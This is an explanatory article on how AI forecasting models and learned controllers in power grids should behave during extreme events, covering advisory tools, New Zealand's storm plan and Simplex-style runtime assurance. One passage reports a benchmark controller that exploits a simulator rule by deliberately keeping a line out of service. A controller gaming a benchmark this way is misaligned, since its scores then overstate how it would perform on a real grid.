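# How AI controllers in power grids, telecoms and logistics should behave in extreme, unfamiliar events

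## What the controllers do, and what makes an event unfamiliar to them

Companies that run power grids, mobile networks and supply chains use AI in daily operation. Software predicts how much electricity a city will use, sorts thousands of alarms for control room staff and, in a few places, operates equipment itself. Most of it was trained on records or simulations of fairly ordinary days. Some of the days that matter most look nothing like these, such as those with a severe solar storm, a blackout spreading from one region to the next, or the restart of a grid that has lost all power. Engineers disagree about what the software should do on such days, and understanding their disagreement requires some knowledge of what it does the rest of the time and what an emergency changes.

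### How a grid is run

A transmission grid carries electricity from power stations to cities at 100,000 to 765,000 volts. An organization called the transmission system operator runs it from a control room. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three constraints for the operator's staff: the flow on each line must stay below the level at which the line overheats, voltage must stay in a safe range, and generation must match consumption.

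That last match shows up as frequency, normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. Large generators on one grid turn in step. When consumption exceeds generation, the shortfall comes out of the energy stored in their spinning masses, they slow down, and frequency changes at a rate of roughly

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is generation minus consumption, $S$ is the combined rating of the running generators and $H$ is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply full output. If a 1.5 GW power station fails on a grid with 30 GW of generators running and an $H$ of 4 seconds, frequency starts to fall by about 0.31 Hz each second. In continental Europe, automatic disconnection of customers begins at 49 Hz, which this grid would reach in a little over three seconds if nothing responded. In practice,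 generators and batteries respond within those seconds, and a slower automatic system then restores the normal frequency over some minutes. Disconnecting customers is part of the defence plan, the emergency actions that engineers set in advance in case these responses are not enough.

Line limits pose a different problem, because nobody can direct power along a chosen route. If a line drops out, its flow moves onto the remaining lines. Suppose three identical parallel lines carry 300 MW each and can take 400 MW. If one drops out, the other two carry 450 MW each and are overloaded, even though every line was at three-quarters of its limit before. Operators therefore run the grid so that it can lose any one element (a line, a transformer, a generator) and still stay within every limit, which engineers call the N-1 rule. In this example, the rule caps each line at 267 MW. To comply, operators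 can change the output of power stations, curtail wind and solar, use storage, or reroute flows by switching lines and rearranging the connections inside substations. Rerouting costs almost nothing, but the number of possible arrangements is enormous, which is much of the reason AI researchers took up the subject.

At a lower level, protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second without anyone's approval. Control-room operators handle events that unfold over minutes and hours. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes operators moving between several interfaces, running simulations and interpreting the results under time pressure.

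### Forecasting models and learned controllers

A forecasting model predicts a quantity that someone uses to make a decision. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power utility, is adopting Google's WeatherNext 2 weather model to improve its demand forecasts. Its finance chief told reporters that a one-degree error can mean a difference of about 100 MW in demand and that a power shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. A mobile operator's model predicts traffic in each cell over the next hour, and a retailer's predicts sales of each product from each warehouse.

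A learned controller chooses actions using a rule learned from data or simulated experience rather than written by an engineer. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presented Grid Mind, an early learned controller for grids that adjusted voltages on a small simulated network with 14 connection points. In a mobile network, such a controller might switch off spare radio channels at night and switch them back on when traffic returns. In logistics, it might set how much stock each warehouse reorders.

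The boundary between forecasting and control is less clear than the definitions suggest. In Shenzhen, the local grid company's AI model predicts where equipment will overload, and a predicted overload immediately triggers requests to "virtual power plants", firms that pool car chargers, air conditioners and batteries and can turn them down (科技日报, China's Science and Technology Daily, 2026, *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年*). Although the model only forecasts, a wrong forecast can cause real equipment to be turned down.

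Researchers train most learned controllers for grids by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. At each step $t$ the controller receives a description of the grid, the state $s_t$, and takes an action $a_t$. It then gets a reward $r$, for instance a high one when no line is overloaded. Training adjusts the rule so as to raise

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

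the expected sum of rewards from a starting state $s$, with $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, giving later rewards less weight. Nobody would let half-trained software experiment on a live grid, so this happens in a simulator. The French operator RTE publishes a widely used one, Grid2Op, which advances in steps of five minutes. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, takes another route and trains a frequency controller on a grid's past operating records, with a separate check on its commands. That removes the need for experiments, but it ties the controller to whatever happened to occur in the years on record.

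The expectation in the formula is an average that weights each situation by how often it occurs. If a severe emergency fills one training episode in 100,000, handling it badly hardly lowers the score, unless engineers repeat the episode or attach a huge penalty to failure. If the simulator contains no such emergency, the score doesn't reflect how the controller would handle one.

### What is in service in late 2026

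*AI In Grid Operations*, by the consultancy Verdantix, concludes that utilities are adopting AI fastest for decision support in forecasting, planning and equipment maintenance, and only to a limited extent for autonomous real-time control. *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments*, in T&D World, reports that the most mature uses in an April 2026 survey of executives at 60 US utilities were inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. In Sichuan, a platform launched in July handles forecasting and dispatch for a 10 GW complex of hydropower, wind and solar. Its operator told Xinhua that predicting river inflow and planning around it now takes about ten minutes, down from one to two hours (*China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation*, 2026).

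In several control rooms, AI only advises. At TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, a tool called GridOptions recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis that drew on observation in that control room, found that such tools remained one-directional, with the tool recommending and a person deciding. California's grid operator uses AI agents to check more than 500 planned equipment outages each night in under eight minutes, and human reviewers have the final say. This account comes from *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive of the company that sells the system, so it may overstate the system's merits, but the division of labour is clear enough. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators, wants guarantees that AI will support operators and not displace their oversight.

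AI also acts on live equipment, mostly at lower voltages and on a small scale. The Shenzhen model, in service for a year by September, filters the 20,000 to 30,000 alarms that reach the city's distribution desk each day. In 2026 it also became part of the "self-healing" scheme that reroutes power around faults, which now restores 10,000-volt equipment in 1.5 minutes on average. These are the grid company's own figures, and they do not separate the model's contribution from that of conventional automation. *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* reports that Sandia National Laboratories tested an AI-driven voltage controller at two sites in Texas. Voltage ran closer to its target over a full day with the controller on than over a full day with it off. Two days of testing provide some evidence about ordinary operation but none about rare events. *UK-first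 trial of AI Grid Technology* describes a British trial in which National Grid used AI to cut the power draw of a cluster of 96 data-centre chips by more than a third in under a minute.

Learned control of a whole transmission grid is still confined to simulators. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies that apply reinforcement learning to real industrial energy systems, and *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) makes a similar observation about connected systems in general, including power grids. AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, railways and air traffic, studies everything from full human control to full AI control but tests its methods in simulated environments, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grid tasks, comes with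 a warning that a high score does not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

A November 2026 result shows why that warning is needed, and also that good automatic control need not involve learning. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, built a controller for a simulated grid with 118 connection points. It proposes actions with standard power-flow mathematics, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the best. It has no learned decision rule, and it kept the grid running to the end in 189 of 208 test scenarios. However, part of the design exploits a rule in the benchmark that real outages don't follow. The simulated attacker cancels its attack on a region if one of the region's attackable lines is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected on purpose.

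Even regulators are unsure how much AI utilities use in total. Utility Dive reported that New York's Public Service Commission ordered an inventory in September 2026 after finding that the extent of AI use in utility operations "remains unclear".

### A forecast for −15 °C

A hypothetical utility trains two models to forecast a town's electricity demand, using several years of records with temperatures all between 0 and 35 °C. In cool weather, demand rises by 20 MW for each degree below 15 °C, from 1,000 MW at 15 °C to 1,300 MW at freezing. Actual demand varies by about 20 MW around that line because people's routines vary. The two models are equally accurate on the recorded days, but they give different forecasts for a night at −15 °C. One continues the straight line and forecasts 1,600 MW. The other is made of decision trees, a common choice for this job, and averages the most similar days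 on record. Those days were near freezing, so it forecasts only about 1,300 MW.

Suppose the town's heat pumps switch on electric backup heaters below −5 °C, and demand then rises by 50 MW for each degree the temperature drops. Actual demand is 1,900 MW. One forecast is 300 MW too low and the other is 600 MW too low, and the utility could not have known from its records which to prefer.

Conditions are out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, when they differ so much from the training data that a model's past accuracy is no guide. The model's answer may still be right. The straight line might have held in a town with gas heating, but the utility would have had no grounds for expecting it to. Whether conditions are unfamiliar doesn't always depend on a single number. Both models would probably do fine at −1 °C, but a 5 °C day during a general strike would be unfamiliar even though the temperature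 is well within the training range.

The example also shows two kinds of uncertainty. The 20 MW of scatter is ordinary randomness, and more years of similar weather would not remove it. The 300 MW gap between the models reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant data, and a few recorded nights at −15 °C would close most of it. The two are easy to confuse. A model that took its error margins from the records would attach roughly ±40 MW to its forecast for −15 °C as well, because the records contain no larger scatter, even though the models differ by 300 MW at that temperature.

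### What can change

On the −15 °C night, only the inputs have changed. The town responds to cold as it always would have, but the model has no examples of temperatures that low.

A second hazard is a change in how the system responds to the controller's actions. When two identical parallel lines share a flow, cutting generation by 100 MW at the sending end relieves each line by 50 MW. If one line trips, the same cut takes 100 MW off the remaining line, so a controller that learned the old ratio will cut twice as much generation as it should. Sometimes an action has the opposite of its usual effect. Some transformers can adjust their winding ratio to raise customers' voltage, which usually helps. Close to a voltage collapse, the same adjustment makes customers draw more power and lowers the voltage of the high-voltage grid further.

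A controller can also face an unfamiliar situation while the grid is behaving normally, if a meter sticks, a data link fails or readings arrive late. Simulations tend to leave these faults out. A Sandia National Laboratories engineer said simulations do not really capture communication problems, so the team tested its controller on real inverters with delayed messages. A frozen reading is hard to recognise as a fault because it is well within the range of the training data.

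Emergencies tend to bring several of these changes at once, which is worse than the sum of their separate effects because one change can make another harder to detect. For example, an engineer who suspects that the grid's response has changed would compare predicted flows with measured ones, but that comparison is unreliable if the meters are failing too.

### Three emergencies

A geomagnetic storm begins when a cloud of magnetised plasma from the Sun strikes the Earth's magnetic field. Electric currents high in the atmosphere surge and change the magnetic field at ground level over seconds to minutes. This induces an electric field in the ground, on the order of a few volts per kilometre in a severe storm. A long power line with earthed transformers at both ends forms a circuit through the soil. At 2 volts per kilometre, a 200 km line has 400 volts driving current around that circuit, which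 produces 100 amperes if the resistance is 4 ohms. This geomagnetically induced current changes so slowly compared with the grid's 50 Hz current that it acts as direct current. It adds a constant offset to the magnetism of the transformer's iron core, which then saturates once in every cycle. A saturated transformer heats up, distorts the waveform and absorbs a great deal of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains voltage. Voltage falls, and the distortion can trip the devices that support it. This brought down Québec's grid in about a minute and a half in March 1989. Such storms are difficult for a model because temperature, demand and wind may all be normal, and an ordinary demand or congestion model has no input for the electric field in the ground. The assumption that a transformer's reactive power follows from its load also no longer holds. The storm also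 disturbs the satellite signals that some grid sensors use to time their measurements.

In a cascading blackout, the failure of one element overloads or upsets others, relays disconnect them, and the disturbance spreads. In the classic case it spreads through overloaded lines, but in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 it spread through excess voltage. Within seconds the grid may split into islands with a layout that appears in no record. The defence plan cuts off whole districts, so demand falls for reasons unrelated to weather or the time of day. Simulators do little to prepare controllers for this. In the benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used, an episode ends as soon as the simulator finds no workable power flow, so a controller trained on such a benchmark gets no experience beyond the point where a blackout starts. Each step also lasts five minutes, which is too long to show how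 a blackout spreads within seconds.

A black start is the restart of a dead grid from generators that need no outside power, such as some hydroelectric plants. Operators energise a few lines, connect a block of customers, let frequency settle and repeat. The restarted system is tiny at first, so it responds very differently from the full grid. By the formula for frequency given earlier, connecting 50 MW of customers to the 30 GW grid lowers frequency by about 0.01 Hz a second. On a 500 MW island with the same $H$, the rate is over 0.6 Hz a second. Demand forecasts also become unreliable, because the models commonly rely on recent demand, which is now zero. When a district is reconnected, its refrigerators and heaters all start together, so it can draw far more power than it did before the blackout. Meanwhile, the backup batteries in substations and telecom sites are running down, and measurements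 are lost as they run out.

### Three views of what the AI should do

Some people think AI should only advise, with people making every decision, especially in an emergency. Others would let a learned controller run the system in familiar conditions, then hand over to a simpler fallback controller, which engineers have checked separately, when conditions become unfamiliar. A third group would keep the AI in control through the emergency because they think people are too slow and simple rules too crude to handle it.

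None of them expects a person to act within the three seconds of the frequency example, which relays and the defence plan already cover. They disagree about the seconds, minutes and hours around it, mostly on questions of fact. They differ on whether learned models fail in extreme events or only get somewhat worse, and whether software can detect that its situation is unfamiliar, including when every reading looks normal. They also differ on whether an operator who has been watching a screen for months can take over in time, and whether the simpler controller depends on assumptions that the same emergency has just broken. Finally, they disagree about what any test can establish about events that have hardly ever happened.

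## The view that AI should advise and people should decide

Grid operators that use AI in the control room usually confine it to giving advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes tools that give staff real-time recommendations to help them make faster, better-informed decisions in critical moments. NESO, the British system operator, reviewed software that looks for better ways to connect a grid's lines and substations. It found such software partly developed and in use at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the US, mostly with support staff running the simulations and advising the operators.

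Some operators see advisory AI as a stage on the way to full automation. NESO estimates that full automation in this area would cost £50–100 million over several years, and it expects the benefits to exceed the savings seen so far. People who hold the advisory view on principle would keep a person in charge of emergencies even if the software worked well on ordinary days.

### The case for leaving decisions to people

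Part of their case is about responsibility. Bessa, who coordinates the AI4REALNET project, says in *AINETUS* that "humans remain accountable." An operator who cuts off a district has to be able to justify that choice to the people who live there, and the choice is not purely technical. Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organising AI for safety* that sorting customers into those who must have power and those who can go without it gives some people priority over others. A model trained on past records may keep applying priorities that no longer make sense. For example, it may treat a school that became an evacuation shelter this morning as empty, because it was empty in last year's data.

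The shelter also illustrates the argument about knowledge. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025), Mussi, Metelli and colleagues from AI4REALNET and its partner companies credit AI with speed and with finding patterns in large datasets, while they credit people with understanding context, judging ethically and adapting to novel situations. Gazos and colleagues go further. They argue that AI controllers cannot come up with truly novel actions because they rely entirely on the system's history, whereas experienced operators combine pieces of old routines into a response that nobody has rehearsed.

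That claim is too strong, even for the narrow, single-task models that Gazos and colleagues had in mind. A controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator can find switching sequences that no operator has ever tried. It is limited by what the simulator contains, which may go well beyond the historical record. A more defensible claim is that people can use information that nobody thought to put in the simulator, such as a phone call from a substation engineer who smells burning oil. Neither paper measures how well operators do this under pressure.

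The remaining argument is that an operator can refuse a wrong recommendation before it does any damage, whereas a wrong command from the software can open a circuit breaker immediately. For example, if the software proposes sending more power down a line, an operator who knows that a repair crew is working beside it can refuse.

### Three ways of sharing control

The AI4REALNET project has worked out in some detail how people and AI might divide the work. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the Swiss and German railways, and the air traffic organisation NAV Portugal. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the project's three modes of interaction between people and AI.

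In "AI-assisted full human control", software gathers and combines information and may suggest actions, but a person carries out every one. If a line is close to overloading, the screen might list several remedies, and the operator picks one and does the switching. In "joint human-AI decision-making", the software and the operator can each observe, decide and act independently. The software might turn down a battery while the operator rearranges a substation, so each has to track what the other is doing. In "full AI-based control", the operator gives the software a task, such as keeping a region within its limits, and the software chooses and executes the actions. If the software develops a fault, control has to return to a less automated mode in which people can intervene in detail.

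The project belongs only partly to the advisory camp, because Leyli-abadi and colleagues think the right mode depends on the situation. On critical decisions, however, the project is close to the advisory view. Mussi and colleagues report that it assessed its planned uses against a European checklist for trustworthy AI. They concluded that final decisions should stay under human supervision and that operators must be able to revert to manual control. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled how far such supervision is feasible in practice.

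### GridOptions

TenneT's GridOptions tool works only in the first mode. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version, which covers a part of the Dutch 110,000-volt grid with nine substations whose internal connections operators can rearrange. Staff use it in the evening, when they check whether the next day's flows will be safe and can wait about an hour for the results.

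The tool starts by calculating the flows for each permitted arrangement of the nine substations at each step of the next day, including the outages that the N-1 rule covers. A simplified, linear form of the power-flow equations makes this fast enough. It discards arrangements that would break a security limit and favours those that stay safe for many hours. It then looks for the best sequence of arrangements through the day, which means the one with the lowest total cost

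$$C = \sum_{t}\sum_{i} w_i\, c_i(\tau_t, \tau_{t+1})$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the arrangement at time $t$, and each $c_i$ measures something operators want to keep low, such as the load on the most heavily used line or the amount of switching. The weight $w_i$ is how much that item matters. Once the weights are fixed, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the sequence with the lowest weighted total.

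Choosing the weights is harder. Suppose the usual arrangement would load the busiest line to 98% of its limit at noon, and an alternative would reduce that to 85% but require switching at two substations. The better choice depends on how much the operator minds the extra switching. GridOptions therefore draws many sets of weights at random, finds the best sequences for each set, groups similar results and keeps 20 to 30 of them. It recalculates these with the full equations in the simulator that TenneT's staff normally use, and shows them side by side. The operator makes the final choice and can consider information that was not available when the tool ran. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that operators are less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little when they see evidence for and against several options than when they can only accept or reject a single proposal.

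GridOptions is a weaker precedent for advice from machine-learned models than its reputation as an AI tool suggests, because its core searches and optimises using rules that engineers wrote. It can fail in the way the two forecasting models did at −15 °C only through the forecasts it takes as input. TenneT's later research takes the same approach. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents one method that enumerates the options exactly and another that searches them with an evolutionary algorithm. Leyli-abadi and colleagues add that GridOptions still needs a way to quantify its uncertainty, and that more advanced modes of sharing control should wait until the current version has proved reliable.

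### New Zealand's storm plan

A solar storm in May 2024 tested the idea that well-advised people can manage an extreme event. People made the decisions with advice from a physics model, and no learned controller was involved.

In November 2001, a geomagnetic storm damaged a transformer in Dunedin, New Zealand, beyond repair. Transpower, which owns and operates the country's transmission grid, responded with a procedure for protecting transformers in the lower South Island. Two decades later, researchers modelled much larger storms and found that 13% to 35% of the country's transformers would carry damaging currents for extended periods. These transformers were spread across both islands, so a regional procedure was not enough. *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 “Gannon” G5 Storm*, by Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues, describes the national plan that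 followed and its first use.

In August 2022 the researchers joined Transpower's operators in their simulation room. Their model calculates the electric field in the ground from magnetic measurements and the conductivity of the Earth's crust, then works out the induced current through each transformer. When the researchers proposed disconnecting a line to block a route for the current, the operators tested in their own simulator whether the grid stayed stable and could still deliver power. When the operators suggested a change, the researchers checked how it affected the induced currents. Several of the lines the two groups chose were the only direct link between two substations, and the researchers would not have considered disconnecting those without the operators' knowledge of the network.

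The finished plan called for disconnecting 24 lines and one transformer winding. In the model, it reduced the induced current in 27 of the 30 transformers most at risk. Transpower trained its control room staff and declared the plan operational in mid-2023.

The storm reached New Zealand at about 17:00 UTC on 10 May 2024. Within half an hour a transformer in South Dunedin tripped, probably because of accumulated sulphur deposits rather than the storm. Its loss roughly doubled the current at the nearby Halfway Bush substation, where the researchers had expected the highest values. At about 21:00 Transpower declared a grid emergency, and its staff carried out the South Island part of the plan in around ten minutes. Shortly after midnight, following an alert that the storm had reached the top level of the official scale, they carried out the North Island part. They adapted the written plan as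 they went, because maintenance and other outages had already changed the network.

At one transformer at Halfway Bush, the measured current peaked at 99 A. The model gave a peak of 102 A with the plan and about 200 A without it, so the plan roughly halved the peak there. Another transformer at Halfway Bush reached 112.7 A, the highest current that Transpower measured and a record for the country. Across the country, the model showed that the plan reduced current at 30 substations, by an average of 12 A, and increased it at 14, by an average of 3 A. No customers lost power.

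The uninterrupted supply is weak evidence that the plan worked, because the power might have stayed on without it. The halved current is better evidence, because the model's estimate was so close to the measured peak. The case also shows that other tools may still be able to assess an event unlike any in a learned model's training data. The physics model could assess a storm larger than any on record, and a grid layout that had never existed, because the laws of induction and resistance would be the same in both.

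Transpower and the researchers designed the plan for much larger storms; the 2024 storm reached only about 10% of their extreme scenario. If the network stays the same, induced current rises in proportion to the electric field, so a storm ten times as strong would drive roughly 1,000 A through the transformer that carried 99 A, even with the plan in force. The researchers' modelling suggests that the percentage reductions would hold in larger storms, but half of a very large current can still destroy a transformer. Large storms may also trip equipment, which would change the network that the plan assumes, as the fault in South Dunedin did by coincidence. The researchers are now looking at splitting the grid into islands and at devices that block the current at key transformers.

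The delays in this storm also did no harm. The top-level alert arrived 49 minutes after the storm crossed the threshold, and the largest magnetic disturbance in the North Island came at about 22:37, almost an hour and a half before staff there began switching. A stronger storm might have done harm by then. In 1989, Québec's grid collapsed in far less than ten minutes, the time that each half of New Zealand's plan took. After the 2024 storm, New Zealand's electricity industry asked for reliable forecasts, ideally two hours ahead.

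### Keeping learned components out of emergency functions

A person who has the final say can still depend on a model. On the −15 °C night described earlier, an operator who saw the 1,300 MW forecast and scheduled 1,500 MW of generation to be safe would have made every decision and still been 400 MW short.

Cases like this are a reason for a stricter version of the advisory view, in which emergency functions do not depend on learned components, even for information. Relays, the defence plan and the procedures for restarting a grid would rely on measurements, fixed rules and physical models that engineers can check. Railways already have a similar separation. Mussi and colleagues note that signalling works independently of the people and software that reschedule trains, so a bad rescheduling decision can cause delays but cannot create a safety-critical situation.

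Charles Perrow's work on the sociology of accidents gives this version some theoretical support. He argued that systems are prone to serious accidents when they combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in unexpected sequences that operators cannot immediately understand, often because one part serves several functions. Coupling is tight when one step follows another quickly, with little room for delay or improvisation. Power grids were one of Perrow's main examples of tight coupling, and adding a learned forecast can make their interactions more complex. If the same forecast determines how much reserve to hold, when to charge the batteries and which lines can be taken out for repair, one error will affect all three. The three plans will also be consistent with one another, which makes the error harder to notice.

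Gazos and colleagues, a team of sociologists and computer scientists, turned these ideas into five descriptors for judging how AI affects a system. They applied them to microgrids, which are small grids that can disconnect from the main grid and run on their own.

| Descriptor | Range | What AI may change in a microgrid |
|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | Linear to complex | Several functions come to depend on one forecast, so its errors spread |
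| Mode of control | Tight to loose coupling | Good forecasts give more time to react, while slow fault detection takes time away |
| Points of control | Centralised to decentralised | A central controller sees the whole grid but can bring it all down, while local ones react faster but must stay synchronised |
| System dynamics | Low to high | AI copes well with daily fluctuations, but new equipment can make retraining necessary |
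| Adaptive capacity | Low to high | Controllers get a more detailed picture of known conditions but may not respond properly outside them |

Not all of these findings support the stricter version. More accurate forecasts loosen the coupling by giving operators time to prepare for a jump in demand, and excluding learned forecasts from emergencies would lose that time. Gazos and colleagues were more worried about combinations of AI functions. The software that manages a microgrid's energy relies on forecasts and fault detection, which in turn rely on it, and they found no discussion in the literature of what happens when all three functions use AI. Their advice, which falls well short of a ban, is to track how the components depend on one another, have a conventionally programmed controller that can take over, and make sure the system can stop safely so that people can step in.

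Their analysis also relies only on published research, most of it on microgrids that existed only in simulations and experiments. It identifies ways AI could make accidents more likely but cannot show how often they would happen. A rival school of researchers disputes Perrow's pessimism. They studied organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems reliably, and attribute that reliability to extensive training and a willingness to give authority to whoever is best placed to act. If they are right, the risk from a learned component depends heavily on the organisation that trains and maintains it.

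### Advice that comes too late or goes unexamined

The main objection to the advisory view is that advice is useless if it arrives too late or if the operator accepts it without thinking. AI4REALNET's researchers take both problems seriously. Mussi and colleagues describe the timing problem with what they call the last time to decide:

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{lead}}$$

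The lead time is how long an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to reduce its output, the operator has 8 minutes to notice the problem, read the advice and choose. A tool that takes an hour to produce advice would be no help. According to Koster, operators at TenneT increasingly have to deal with congestion as it happens, and the shortage of time forces them to accept worse solutions.

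One reply is to make more of the decisions in advance. Mussi and colleagues recommend planning preventive actions when operators can foresee a problem, the lead time is critical or the risk is high. New Zealand did the difficult thinking in 2022, leaving only some adjustments and switching for the night of the storm. Another reply is to speed up the advice. Bessa argues that conventional control room tools can be too slow for decisions such as rearranging substations in real time, and presents AI assistants as a remedy. The drawback for the advisory view is that when there is less time, a fast learned model becomes more attractive but the operator has less chance to check its recommendation.

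Unthinking acceptance is harder to deal with. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an operator in an emergency who trusts the AI's recommendations too much and neglects a manual intervention that would have relieved an overloaded line. The failure then spreads, causing widespread outages. People who only watch automation also become less vigilant and eventually lose skill. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can leave people with less understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations.

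People who hold this view respond by proposing tools that keep the operator thinking. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's, and having the tool flag any action it is recommending for the first time. Mussi and colleagues would make the operator a "director" who gives instructions to AI agents, because they think an active role holds people's attention better than supervision does. But they concede that there is little evidence so far on whether more transparent AI improves operators' response times, workload or awareness of the situation.

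These remedies also take time. Operators who compare several options and test their own plan could easily use up the eight minutes in the example above. The case for the advisory view is strong when an event gives hours of notice and operators have prepared for it. When only minutes remain, the view depends on operators judging a recommendation quickly without simply trusting it, and its supporters have not yet shown that operators can do this.

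## The view that AI should hand over to a simpler, verified controller

When an operator has too little time to judge what the AI recommends, a simpler fallback controller could take over from the learned one. The switch would happen automatically, before the system reached a state the fallback could not handle. Engineers call this kind of design runtime assurance.

Some fighter aircraft can already hand over to a simpler, verified controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The method would work the same way if a neural network had been flying instead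 of a person, because it relies only on what the aircraft is doing and what the rescue manoeuvre can achieve.

The method's main attraction is that nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback instead, and they don't have to repeat that work each time someone retrains the network.

### How Simplex works

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified controller, a fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about 20 years earlier and argues that machine learning has made such techniques more important.

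At every control step, the learned controller proposes an action, and the monitor uses a model of the system to calculate the state it would lead to. If the fallback could still keep the system within its limits from that state, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, it discards the action and switches to the fallback.

The states from which the fallback can still succeed form the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a set of states within the system's limits that the system is guaranteed not to leave while the fallback is in control. The recoverable set is usually smaller than the set of all states within the limits. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. The set also depends on the fallback, so a car with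 better brakes has a larger recoverable set.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, or have the monitor simulate the fallback from the current state at each step and check that it leaves the system in a safe state. According to Hobbs and colleagues, advance calculation can become intractable for complex systems, so a large grid would probably need the simulation. However, the simulation's predictions get less reliable the further ahead they run.

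A second learned controller would make a poor fallback, because two networks trained on the same records may well fail at the same time. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy leaves a system vulnerable to faults that its learned components share.

### One line and one storm

Suppose a line has a limit of 1,000 MW and its flow is rising by 20 MW a minute. The fallback orders a power station at the sending end to reduce its output. The station takes 5 minutes to respond and then removes 40 MW a minute. The flow rises by another 100 MW in those 5 minutes, so the AI must hand over to the fallback by the time the flow reaches 900 MW. The flow then peaks at 1,000 MW and falls by 20 MW a minute.

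If $F$ is the flow, $r$ its rate of rise, $d$ the delay, $c$ the rate at which the fallback removes flow and $L$ the limit, the line is recoverable when

$$F + r\,d \le L \quad\text{and}\quad r \le c$$

At 950 MW the line is still within its limit but no longer recoverable, because the flow would peak at 1,050 MW. If the meter reports only once a minute, the monitor should switch at 880 MW, since the flow could pass 900 MW between readings.

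If a storm doubles the rise to 40 MW a minute and the monitor still switches at 900 MW, the flow climbs by 200 MW before the station responds. It then stays at 1,100 MW, because the fallback removes exactly as much as the storm adds. The monitor, station and meter all work as designed, but the engineers chose the threshold for a slower rise. Switching at 800 MW would hold the flow at 1,000 MW. If the rise stays above 40 MW a minute, the flow will keep climbing whatever the threshold.

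The engineers could set the threshold at 800 MW permanently, but then the fallback would take over on many ordinary evenings when the learned controller was coping well. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that a monitor could trivially ensure safety by rejecting everything the advanced controller proposes. Frequent false alarms can also make people less willing to use the system. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

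A better monitor would measure the rate of rise and recalculate the threshold every minute. That would handle this storm, provided the delay and the removal rate stayed as the engineers assumed.

### Filtering actions instead of switching

An action filter leaves the learned controller in charge and blocks or alters only its dangerous actions. The two main types are shields, which handle discrete choices such as opening a circuit breaker, and control barrier functions, which handle quantities that vary continuously.

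A shield enforces a logical rule by blocking some of the learned controller's actions. Suppose the rule is that a hospital with two supply lines must never lose power, and the engineers assume that faults never take out both lines together. If the controller disconnected one line, a fault on the other would black out the hospital, so the shield blocks the disconnection. More generally, a shield permits an action only if every state that could follow is still in the "winning region", the set of states from which some strategy can keep to the rule whatever happens next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method, found that its main drawback was needing at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

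If a storm takes out both of the hospital's lines, the shield cannot help. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that, in general, no strategy can guarantee the rule from outside the winning region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) notes that a shield whose only rule is to avoid bad states may block every action, leaving the controller deadlocked.

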